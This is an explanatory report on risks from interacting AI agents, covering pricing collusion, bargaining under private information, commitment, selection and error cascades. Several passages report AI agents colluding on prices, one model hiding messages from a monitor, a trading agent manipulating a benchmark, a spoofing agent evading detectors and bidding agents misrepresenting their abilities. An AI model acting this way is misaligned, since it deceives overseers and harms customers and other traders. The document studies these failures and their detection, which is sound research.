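The evidence on pricing algorithms is also mixed. In *Algorithmic collusion*, a review of the early experiments, Dorner (2021) found that neural-network learners seemed to collude sooner than Q-learners but ended with lower profits. When the two types competed, the neural network exploited the Q-learner instead of colluding with it. Unequal ability may therefore protect customers for a while, though the protection would fade if every firm bought the better software.

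### Slow learners and simple markets

Calvano and colleagues' programs took about 850,000 periods to settle with typical settings. That is more than a year and a half for a firm that changes its price every minute, and 97 years for one that changes it hourly. Few companies would wait that long, especially while the program was experimenting with random prices.

Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue but reply that prices start to rise much earlier. A firm could also train its program in a simulator first, but the program would then face a rival it had never trained with, which greatly weakens collusion. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired finished programs from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. As in the lever game, each program had learned a convention that the other didn't share.

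When the original programs kept learning after a change of partner, they partly recovered. Their profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, then rose again over tens of thousands of periods. At one price a minute, that takes weeks or months, which is much more realistic than learning from nothing. Language models weaken the objection further, because in the quantity experiment they settled into their pattern within 50 rounds.

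The other complaint is that these markets are too simple, with two similar firms, stable demand and no newcomers. Yet when demand varied at random, the index fell only from 0.85 to 0.80, and firms with different costs still colluded. According to Dorner, Hettich (2021) used neural networks and found slightly raised profits even with ten firms. The more serious objection is the gap between the laboratory's software and the software that companies use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) says there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. The German petrol data are better evidence on that point than another simulation would be, although they can't show what the software had learned.

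### Detection and remedies

High prices alone do not prove collusion. Costs may have risen, or the software may be faulty, as when two Amazon bots pushed a textbook to $24 million in a runaway loop. Investigators could look for punishment of price cuts, but *Learning to Charge More* warns that such tests miss programs that keep prices high without punishment. It also cites a proposed statistical audit that would let a regulator use the data an algorithm collects to check whether its behaviour is plausibly non-collusive.

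Investigators with access to the software could force a price cut, calculate a rival's best reply or swap in an unfamiliar partner, as described above. A program that sets high prices only with one partner has learned something specific to that pair. For language models, Nakamura and colleagues recommend checking both messages and actions, because either can look innocent when the other doesn't.

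The proposed remedies mostly come from small simulations. Hammond and colleagues list a few, such as restricting algorithms to a coarser set of prices and changing how they learn. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) suggests building a penalty into the learning rule, but the right penalty depends on the market, so a regulator would need to know a good deal about demand to set it.

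*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) proposes a market mechanism that weakens the punishment keeping prices up. This should help with agents that rely on punishment, as the paper's agents did, but it might not affect agents that don't.

The obvious rule of hiding rivals' prices from the algorithms could backfire. When Eschenbaum and colleagues, as summarised by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, let each algorithm use only its own last price, collusion continued even after the algorithms were paired with new partners.

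Nakamura and colleagues tested two simpler measures on teams of language models: monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records. Both significantly reduced collusion. An operator who runs the whole team can easily do both, but rival companies will not show each other their agents' messages.

### What the law covers

Competition law mostly targets agreements. According to *Learning to Charge More*, tacit coordination without communication was generally lawful as of 2025, and so were high prices set by autonomous algorithms that never communicate. The algorithmic pricing cases in US courts by then had involved human agreement. In the Topkins case, for instance, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. If each seller had instead installed a Q-learner without communicating with the others, prices might have been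 just as high, but prosecutors would have had no agreement to point to.

The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which US Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2024, would ban pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' *nonpublic* data. The ban targets software that pools confidential information from several firms. It would not cover Calvano and colleagues' programs, which saw only the prices that any customer could see. The bill would also create a tool for auditing pricing algorithms, which could catch such programs if auditors tested how they respond to a rival's price cut.

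## Private information, weak commitment and selection pressure

Two failed deals can look alike but have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help the other. Hammond and colleagues therefore pair their failure modes with risk factors. Three of these factors work through the agents: what each one knows, what it can promise, and which kinds of agent survive training and use.

### Used cars and the limits of bargaining

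The standard example of information asymmetry is the used-car market, which the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and half are bad, and only a car's owner knows which kind it is.

| | Worth to the owner | Worth to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Good car | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Bad car | 3,000 | 4,000 |

Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But buyers who can't tell the cars apart will pay at most 7,000, the average of 10,000 for a good car and 4,000 for a bad one. Owners of good cars would rather keep them at that price. Once they withdraw, buyers realise that only bad cars remain and offer no more than 4,000. Each unsold good car wastes 2,000. This counts as a conflict, because a sale at 9,000 would have left both sides better off.

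An owner can't solve this by saying the car is good, since the owner of a bad car would say the same. An independent inspection would help, but it costs money.

Suppose a buyer and a seller each know privately what an object is worth to them, and either might value it more. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no trading rules can then guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, if both take part willingly, both report whatever value suits them, and nobody outside subsidises the trade. In the textbook case, where both values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, even the best rules allow a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. They block 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones, so the traders lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

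The proof assumes traders who calculate perfectly, so more intelligent agents run into the same limit.

### A demand that leads to a fight

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever go to war, since fighting destroys value that they could have shared in a settlement. One of his answers was private information.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6. Fighting costs A 10 and costs B either 10 or 40. B knows its own cost, but A considers the two values equally likely. The fight could be a war or a lawsuit between two companies whose agents handle the negotiation.

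A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting. B expects 40 − 10 = 30 if its cost is low and 40 − 40 = 0 if its cost is high. A makes one demand, and B either accepts what is left or fights.

| A's demand | If B's cost is low | If B's cost is high | A's average | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | B accepts 30 | B accepts 30 | 70 | 0 |
| 100 | B fights, and A gets 50 | B accepts 0 | 75 | 10 |

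A high-cost B is indifferent between accepting 0 and fighting, so a careful A might demand 99 instead of 100, which changes little. Either way, the greedy demand gives A more on average, so making it is no mistake given what A knows, but it leads to a fight half the time. Each fight wastes 20, the two sides' combined costs, and leaves A with 50 and B with 30, when both would have done better with a peaceful split of 60 and 40.

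More generally, if p is the probability that B's cost is low, A earns 100 − 50p on average by demanding 100. This is more than 70 whenever p is below 0.6.

B can't prevent the fight by announcing that its cost is low, because a high-cost B would make the same announcement, hoping to get 30 instead of nothing. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI may not solve such problems by default, because the problems come from incentives rather than a lack of ability.

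An AI agent might be able to prove its principal's true cost by showing verified records or parts of its own code, which would help more than talk. But a low-cost B has little reason to do so, because A would then demand 70 and leave B with 30, which is what B expects from fighting. A could promise to demand only 65 from any B that proves its cost is low. Then A gets 65 instead of 50, B gets 35 instead of 30, and a high-cost B can't fake the proof. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2023 result by DiGiovanni and Clifton that agents can reach new efficient equilibria if they can reveal private information on condition that it won't be used against them.

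Proof doesn't benefit everyone, however. If A had believed that B's cost was low with probability 0.7, it would have demanded 70 and there would have been no fights. Once low-cost Bs can prove their cost, A can infer that a silent B has a high cost and demand 100 from it. The proof then prevents no fights and moves 30 from a high-cost B, the weaker party, to A.

### Other routes from private information

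When agents share a goal, as in the earlier example of the urgent parcels, private information does harm only if they can't communicate it. Hammond and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as systems improve, leaving strategic secrecy as the main obstacle to sharing information.

A different gap, between what the agents know and what their overseer knows, makes collusion easier. In the experiment described earlier, one language model tried to pass hidden messages to another while a monitor watched, and it succeeded significantly more often when the two models shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked. Agents built on the same model, or trained on the same private data, could have that advantage without anyone planning it.

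An agent can also create an information asymmetry on purpose. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a trading agent trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading other traders about the state of the market. An earlier study of spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders it intends to cancel, is more encouraging. The spoofing agent could adapt to evade better detectors, but its spoofing then became less effective, as spam does when spammers misspell words to get past a filter.

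### Promises and threats

A fight can also break out when neither side has private information. Suppose A and B dispute a mine worth 100 that nobody can open until next year. If they fight now, A wins with probability 0.6 and each spends 10 on the fight, so A expects 50 and B expects 30. By next year A will have grown stronger and would win with probability 0.9, so B would expect 0 from fighting then.

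A offers to split the mine 65 to 35, which both prefer to fighting now. But B can see that A will be able to demand everything next year, so B fights while it still has a chance. Some historians explain the First World War this way, arguing that Germany feared Russia's growing power and Russia could not credibly promise restraint.

A lacks a credible commitment, a way to bind itself that B believes. A device that held A to 65 would prevent the fight. But A could also use the device to bind itself to a threat to blow up the mine and B's factory unless B gives up the whole mine. Carrying out that threat would gain A nothing, so B could ignore it if A didn't have the device, but with the device in place B has to give in.

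Tools that make promises credible, but not threats, could still help extortionists. A ransomware victim will pay only if it expects the attacker to restore its files, so Hammond and colleagues warn that ransomware would become more effective if hackers could commit to restoring them.

The main historical example is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a Soviet system that entered service in 1985. If its seismic, light, radiation and pressure sensors detect a nuclear strike, it can send a prepared launch order to command posts and missile silos, even if the strike has destroyed the leadership. Without such a system, an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by killing everyone who could order it. Perimeter makes the threat to retaliate credible, but only to an enemy that knows about it, and the Soviet government did not publicise it during the Cold War.

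But such a device may act on a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and waited for confirmation, which never came. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm. Perimeter's sensors detect explosions, not launches, so this error would probably not have triggered it. Still, every automatic deterrent has some rate of false alarms. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year would add up to about 4% over forty years.

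Putting a person in charge reduces that danger, but it also weakens the threat, because an enemy may hope that the person will refuse. A person's presence also does not guarantee control. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American missile defence system identified a British plane as a target. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the identification, and both people on board the plane died.

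### When both sides can commit

The ability to commit generally helps an agent if nobody else has it. In the game of Chicken described earlier, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve.

Suppose instead that both drivers can commit and must decide at the same moment whether to do so. A driver who commits gets 1 if the other does not and −10 if it does. A driver who does not commit gets −1 if the other does, and averages −0.1 if neither does, as in the original game. Committing is therefore the better choice when the chance that the other driver also commits is below about 11%.

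In equilibrium each driver commits 11% of the time. The new option raises the crash rate from 1% to about 2% of meetings and lowers each driver's average payoff from −0.1 to −0.2. Hammond and colleagues call this danger a "commitment race", a term they take from Daniel Kokotajlo.

Commitment can also cause collusion and miscoordination. Rival sellers who can bind one another to a high price don't need the threat of a price war to keep their cartel together. Agents that share a goal have no motive to break their word, but an agent locked into a plan can still miscoordinate with its partners if circumstances change and the partners adapt.

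One remedy is to restrict where agents may bind themselves, and governments have already tried to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command. Another is to build commitments that the parties can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. But an agent that can reopen a bargain can also be pressured into reopening it, so allowing renegotiation loses some of the benefit of commitment.

### Programs that read each other

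Software might be able to establish trust in a way people can't, because one program can read another's code. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 definition of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

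In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Both get 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though they play only once.

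A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself won't cooperate with a copy that has one extra blank line. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more flexible program, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if one can prove "if my cooperation is provable, then I cooperate", one can also prove "I cooperate". The program's code guarantees the first statement, because it cooperates whenever it finds a proof. So a proof of cooperation exists, and both copies can find it.

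Letting programs read each other's code has been hard to make work in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a 2013 tournament tried it, but analysing the code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a follow-up tournament gave entrants a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

Two programs that simulate each other will never finish, but a little randomness solves this. Suppose each program cooperates outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its choice. The chain of simulations ends after about 20 runs on average, when a program cooperates outright, and every earlier program copies that choice. A program that always defects would average 1.1 against this strategy, while one that also uses it gets 2.

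Language models may make code easier to interpret. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models submitted strategies as Python programs and developed ways to parse and adapt to their opponents' programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* uses language models as approximate interpreters instead of relying on exact proofs.

Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications, and studies since then still use simple games. A company would also need to be sure that the code its agent reads is the code the other side is running. Cryptographic proofs might provide that assurance, but much of a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read like a short program. Companies also have reasons to keep their code private. In the bargaining example, a high-cost B whose code revealed its cost would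 lose everything.

Transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* points out that a pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, because players can submit programs that ignore their input. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium. Transparency could also let pricing agents that read each other's code keep prices high from their first meeting, without the long learning that pricing algorithms have needed in experiments.

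### Identifiers and reputation

An agent that can't read another's code can still judge it by its record, if it knows which agent it is dealing with. But software agents are easy to copy, rename and delete, so a cheat can come back under a new name. Hammond and colleagues discuss a 2024 proposal to give each agent a unique identifier, which would make reputation systems possible. The identifier would need to be hard to replace, because the prospect of a bad reputation won't deter an agent that gains more from cheating than it loses by getting a new identity.

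Today's models may not use a record well even when it is reliable. Tewolde and colleagues scored their social dilemmas from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 without any mechanism and 0.32 when each agent saw its new partner's past actions. Adding the history of the partner's own past partners lowered the average to 0.23, though in theory this information should help agents tell justified punishment from selfishness. The models were also less cooperative towards partners that had just cooperated than towards partners with no history.

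A free-form account of what agents did may suit language models better than a list of their moves. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) let self-interested agents gossip about one another in ordinary language. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises that paper as showing that gossip can sustain cooperation when each agent reads the others' messages before it acts.

An agent could also build a reputation for carrying out its threats. Hammond and colleagues think this would often be harder, because the agent would have to accept the losses from carrying out its threats and escape punishment for them.

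### Three kinds of selection

Information and commitment affect what a given group of agents will do, while selection affects which agents are in the group.

| Kind of selection | What changes | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights | The training objective |
| Choice by users and developers | Which models and prompts stay in use | Earnings, cost and satisfaction |
| Cultural transmission | Strategies that agents or people copy | Whose example others follow |

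Training can favour bad behaviour if it rewards agents for doing better than others rather than for doing well. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make its rival lose 3. This lowers its own score, but it gains 2 points on its rival, so a developer who keeps whichever agent wins will end up with spiteful ones. Models also learn habits from human text, such as assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss, which makes negotiators miss deals that would help both.

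In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) studied selection through commercial survival. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, with a slightly altered copy of a successful agent's prompt.

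| Market rule | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 500 for a wrong answer | 37% | 94% |
| Charge of 1 for each token written | 37% | 10% |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% |

Agents in the second market initially wrote about 309 tokens per answer. At that rate, an agent loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. Prompts that led to shorter answers survived longer but left less room for working out the sum. The agents can't have been deliberately exploiting the market, because they never learned the rules, received no feedback and had no memory. The rise in accuracy in the group without payments was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting prompts tended to improve accuracy by itself. The fall in accuracy to 10% happened despite that tendency.

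The collapse is not surprising, because this market was designed to pay for wrong answers. But the experiment shows a harmful change in a whole population that no test of a single agent's intentions would have found. This change also doesn't fit any of the three failure modes, because the agents never had to cooperate or compete directly.

### The arithmetic of imitation

The replicator equation is a simple model of how selection changes a population:

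dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below.

Suppose AI assistants meet in random pairs and play a donation game, in which each can give up 1 point to give its partner 3. If a share x of assistants always help and the rest never do, a helper earns 3x − 1 points on average and a selfish assistant earns 3x. The replicator equation then becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x), which is negative whenever both types exist. Selfish assistants therefore spread, even though each assistant would earn 2 points if all helped and nothing if none did.

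Now suppose assistants have a 50% chance of recognising a selfish partner, and refuse to help when they do. The share of these selective helpers, x, follows dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.5), so it grows when x is above one half and shrinks when x is below. The table shows x calculated in steps of one unit of time.

| Step | Helpers who always help | Selective helpers, starting at 60% | Selective helpers, starting at 40% |
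|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 81% | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 66% | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 43% | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 19% | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 3% | 77% | 23% |

When assistants have some information about each other's reputations, whether selective helpers spread depends on their initial share of the population. More reliable information lowers the share they need. If assistants recognised selfish partners 80% of the time, selective helpers would spread from a starting share of just over 12.5%.

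### Ten generations of language models

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, found that results in real models also depended on starting conditions. Twelve agents each received 10 units and played 12 rounds of a donation game. In each round, a donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received double that amount. Donors could see what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and a short chain of gifts before that. No two agents met twice, so an agent's only selfish reason to give was to protect its reputation.

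The six richest agents then survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs. The table shows how much one sampled agent of each model planned to give at the start of a game, and how the average gift changed in the model's best run.

| Model | Opening gift, generation 1 | Opening gift, generation 10 | Change in average gift per generation |
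|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 62% | +4.35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "moderate" | "moderate" | +1.23% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 6% | −1.65% |

Only Claude's groups grew richer over the generations on average, and only in three of the five runs. In those three, the agents gave away 50 to 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern resembles the one in the replicator model.

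In another version of the experiment, donors could spend some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's. Claude's groups became even richer, while Gemini's agents used this punishment in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

Hammond and colleagues summarise Vallinder and Hughes's study as finding cooperation rates of 80 to 90% for Claude, about 70% and falling for GPT-4, and often below 60% for Gemini. But Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation mainly by the agents' final resources, and by that measure Gemini did better than GPT-4o.

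All three models are now old. Each group consisted of copies of one model, and the study had no control group without selection. Some of the change might therefore come from newcomers tending to write more generous strategies, regardless of which agents survived. Pilgrim and colleagues included their group with random replacement to check for such a bias.

### What later studies found

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applies the method of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) to newer models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Twelve agents with these attitudes then played one another, and those with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, until one attitude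 had taken over.

When the three attitudes started equally common, cooperation won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. But when 10% of moves were randomly flipped, aggression won most often in three combinations, all with Gemini models. When aggressive agents also made up two-thirds of the initial population, they took over in 52 to 77% of runs. That is roughly what chance would produce, so selection did little to counter the aggressive majority.

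Willis and colleagues found that selfish strategies won in larger groups, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves the disagreement as an open question. One likely reason is that an agent playing a single partner repeatedly can punish that partner for defecting, while each agent in Willis and colleagues' games saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round. Any punishment then fell on the whole group, including those who had cooperated.

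The rules of the game may therefore matter more than the models' dispositions. Tewolde and colleagues ran the replicator equation on six models under different rules, starting with equal shares of each. Scores again run from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Rules | Average score at the start | Average score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
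| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection eliminated the little cooperation there was without a mechanism and made cooperation nearly universal with one. But the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models, and didn't allow for developers training new ones to exploit weaknesses in the contracts.

Selection can also strengthen unwanted cooperation. If sellers keep whichever pricing software earns the most, they will tend to keep programs that have learned not to undercut one another. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a language model that repeatedly revised two sellers' strategies led them to coordinate their prices. In another study, agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions and came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more work. Selection can cause miscoordination too. When developers keep the agents that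 work best with familiar partners, those agents can develop private conventions, like those of the Hanabi players, that fail with unfamiliar partners.

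## Network effects, unstable dynamics, collective agency and security

A group of agents could fail because of how its members connect and react to one another, even if each agent had good information, kept its promises and was sensibly trained. Four of the risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list concern the system as a whole, so tests of each agent on its own will tend to miss them.

### Errors that travel

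A network consists of nodes, such as agents, and the connections between them. Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make many networks larger, faster and more densely connected. A mistake at one node can then spread to more nodes, and people have less time to catch it.

The paper includes its own experiment on how facts are lost when models repeatedly rewrite a text. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as a version for teenagers, and after each rewrite another copy of GPT-3.5 answered the same questions from the new text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An average loss of 6% per rewrite is enough to produce this drop, since 0.96 × 0.94⁸ is about 0.59. An editor comparing any one rewrite with the previous version might have noticed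 little wrong.

The experiment does not separate facts that the model dropped from facts that it changed, and the model is old. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a longer relay with Gemini 3.0 Flash. They passed an invented 195-word news story about library renovations along a chain of 100 copies of the model, and repeated this 100 times. Of the 26 details they tracked, 8.8 survived on average. Most of the loss came in the first 20 relays, after which the text barely changed. The story's main names tended to survive, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt soon disappeared. In follow-up experiments, human readers found relayed texts more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

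Each copy had instructions to share "the important parts" of the message, so some of the loss came from following that instruction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises an earlier relay study for telling its agents to be as accurate as possible, which may have suppressed distortion. The measured loss in a chain therefore depends partly on the agents' instructions.

A relay can also keep a claim but change how certain it sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or simplify scientific and medical sentences. One radiology report listed lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase presented it as the explanation. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a text as to lower it. One Claude 4.5 model made 20% of the medical examples more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.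 Changing the prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it. Another language model judged the results, and the human annotators who checked its judgments agreed only weakly with one another.

Ghafouri and Ferrara found a slightly different pattern, in which bold and hesitant texts both drifted towards moderate confidence. The two results are compatible because Belem and colleagues picked half of their medical sentences for containing a hedge, and a hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it.

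Errors build up in ordinary office work too. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, asked for a complex edit, then asked for it to be undone, so a perfect editor would end up with the original. After 20 such steps, the average loss of content was 25% for three leading models and 50% across all 19. More capable models did much better, with Gemini 3.1 Pro keeping 81% and GPT-4o 15%. Most models handled Python code without loss. Only one model worked on each document, but every step ran in a separate session, so the setup resembles a chain of agents handing on a file.

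In translation experiments, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that adding languages or models to the chain often increased the distortion, so using a mixture of models does not necessarily reduce it.

### When an error grows

In a chain, each agent passes its mistake to one other agent. In a denser network, a mistake can multiply. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a condition for this that resembles models of epidemics. Let β be the rate at which agents adopt an error from the agents they read, δ the rate at which agents drop it again, and c a measure of how densely the network connects them. In the early stages, the number of agents with the error multiplies each round by about

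(1 − δ) + βc

so the error spreads if βc is greater than δ and dies out if it is smaller.

If every agent reads the same number of others, c is that number. Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. When each agent reads two others, the number of wrong agents shrinks by 10% a round. When each reads five, the number grows by 20% a round even though the agents are no more gullible, and one wrong agent becomes about six after ten rounds.

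A central coordinator has a similar effect. If 25 agents exchange messages only with one hub, c is the square root of 25, or 5, so errors spread as fast as in the network where everyone reads five others. This fits the paper's experiments, in which errors quickly spread throughout dense or hub-based networks and built up more slowly in decentralised ones.

However, knowing how agents are connected is not enough to predict the damage. *ValueFlow* (2026) tracked how a change in one agent's expressed values affected the rest of the group. A simple formula based on the network's shape and how easily the agents were swayed explained only about 12% of the variation, and for hub-based networks its predictions pointed slightly in the wrong direction. The effect at the most sensitive output was 2.3 to 2.7 times the average, so the paper recommends monitoring the few most sensitive positions instead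 of the average.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to find the agents that need attention. They run the same task twice, once with a planted error, and measure how much each agent's input and output change. If one agent passes on 80% of any error it receives and the next passes on 50%, then 40% of the planted error should reach the end. Where a workflow has several routes, the method adds up the error that arrives by each.

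Across six workflows and three Qwen models, the predicted and measured sensitivity to errors had an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a standard regression. When Yu and colleagues used their diagnosis to choose which agent should receive extra documents, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average and the system used 16% more tokens. This is the most direct evidence for any repair measure against spreading errors. But the comparison is with giving no documents, so it does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent. All the tasks were also questions with known answers, whereas most deployed systems have no answer key for spotting errors.

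### Networks that change shape

The connections between AI agents can change. Agents may start to deal mostly with one another because other agents answer faster and cost less than people. Hammond and colleagues mention an online forum where bots meant to enliven the discussion ended up talking to each other and sidelining the human members. An update by one developer could also connect or disconnect a vast number of agents at once.

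Gradual changes in the connections between agents can have sudden effects. If links form at random, a network consists of small separate clusters as long as each node has fewer than one link on average. Above that point, one large cluster forms, which contains about 18% of all nodes when the average is 1.1 links and 80% when it is 2. A market whose agents keep adding trading partners could therefore change from many isolated groups into a single system in which one failure can reach almost everyone. Real networks are not random, so their thresholds will differ.

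Hammond and colleagues propose monitoring the whole network by tracking what share of interactions takes place between agents, whether clusters form, and which nodes become central. They also suggest simulating networks with smaller, cheaper models in place of the most advanced ones. They do not report testing either proposal, and nobody yet knows how well a simulation with small models would predict the behavior of a real network.

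### Many agents, one model

Agents can also fail together without communicating. Most AI agents run on a small number of models, and copies of the same model share its weaknesses, so they tend to be wrong at the same time.

There is a simple way to measure how much a group loses through this. If N agents have errors with a correlation of r, their average forecast is as good as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

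independent agents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of one model bet on the answers to questions and measured a correlation of about 0.68. Ten copies were therefore worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/0.68, or about 1.5. The market of ten got 67.6% of the questions right, while a single agent on its own got 70.2%. The gap is within the margin of error, but the crowd certainly brought no visible benefit.

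Buying models from several companies protects against shared errors less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation would appear among any competent forecasters, because a surprising outcome makes them all wrong in the same direction. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. Tests with several wrong options provide better evidence. On such tests, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

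The effect matters most where people use one system to catch another's mistakes. Suppose five programs each fail on 10% of inputs and the majority decides. If their failures were independent, the majority would be wrong 0.9% of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises a study by Nogueira and colleagues of code from twelve models, in which majority voting among five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given. In this example, the majority would then be wrong more than 5.4% of the time. The same paper cites work showing that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it.

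Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models, monitoring for correlated behaviour and rolling out updates gradually. The measurements support monitoring more than they support counting suppliers. A buyer needs to check whether two models fail on the same cases.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. If this applies to AI models, each company has an incentive to use the same leading model as its rivals, and variety is unlikely to arise by itself.

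### Feedback loops

Agents that adapt to one another can go wrong even if each follows a sensible rule. In 2011, two Amazon bots pushed the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. Hammond and colleagues give the price but not the bots' rules. In the usual account, one bot set its price at about 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at about 1.2706 times. The first seller presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper, and a seller with a better reputation might well charge 27% more than the cheapest offer.

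Together, the two rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.268, in every round. At that rate, a $100 book costs more than $1,000 after ten rounds and about $23 million after 52. If the second program had used a multiplier below 1.0017, the product would have been less than 1 and the price would have fallen towards zero. A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the rise. This was neither collusion nor conflict in any useful sense, since neither program had a goal that the price served.

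The best-known feedback loop occurred on 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. US regulators traced the start to one fund's automated program for selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading algorithms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

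Researchers and prosecutors have disputed parts of this account. Hammond et al. cite a 2017 study by Kirilenko et al., which concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing orders he never meant to carry out, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. It is still unclear how much his orders contributed to the crash. The disagreement is mostly about what triggered the fall, and few people doubt that fast algorithms reacting to one another made it steeper.

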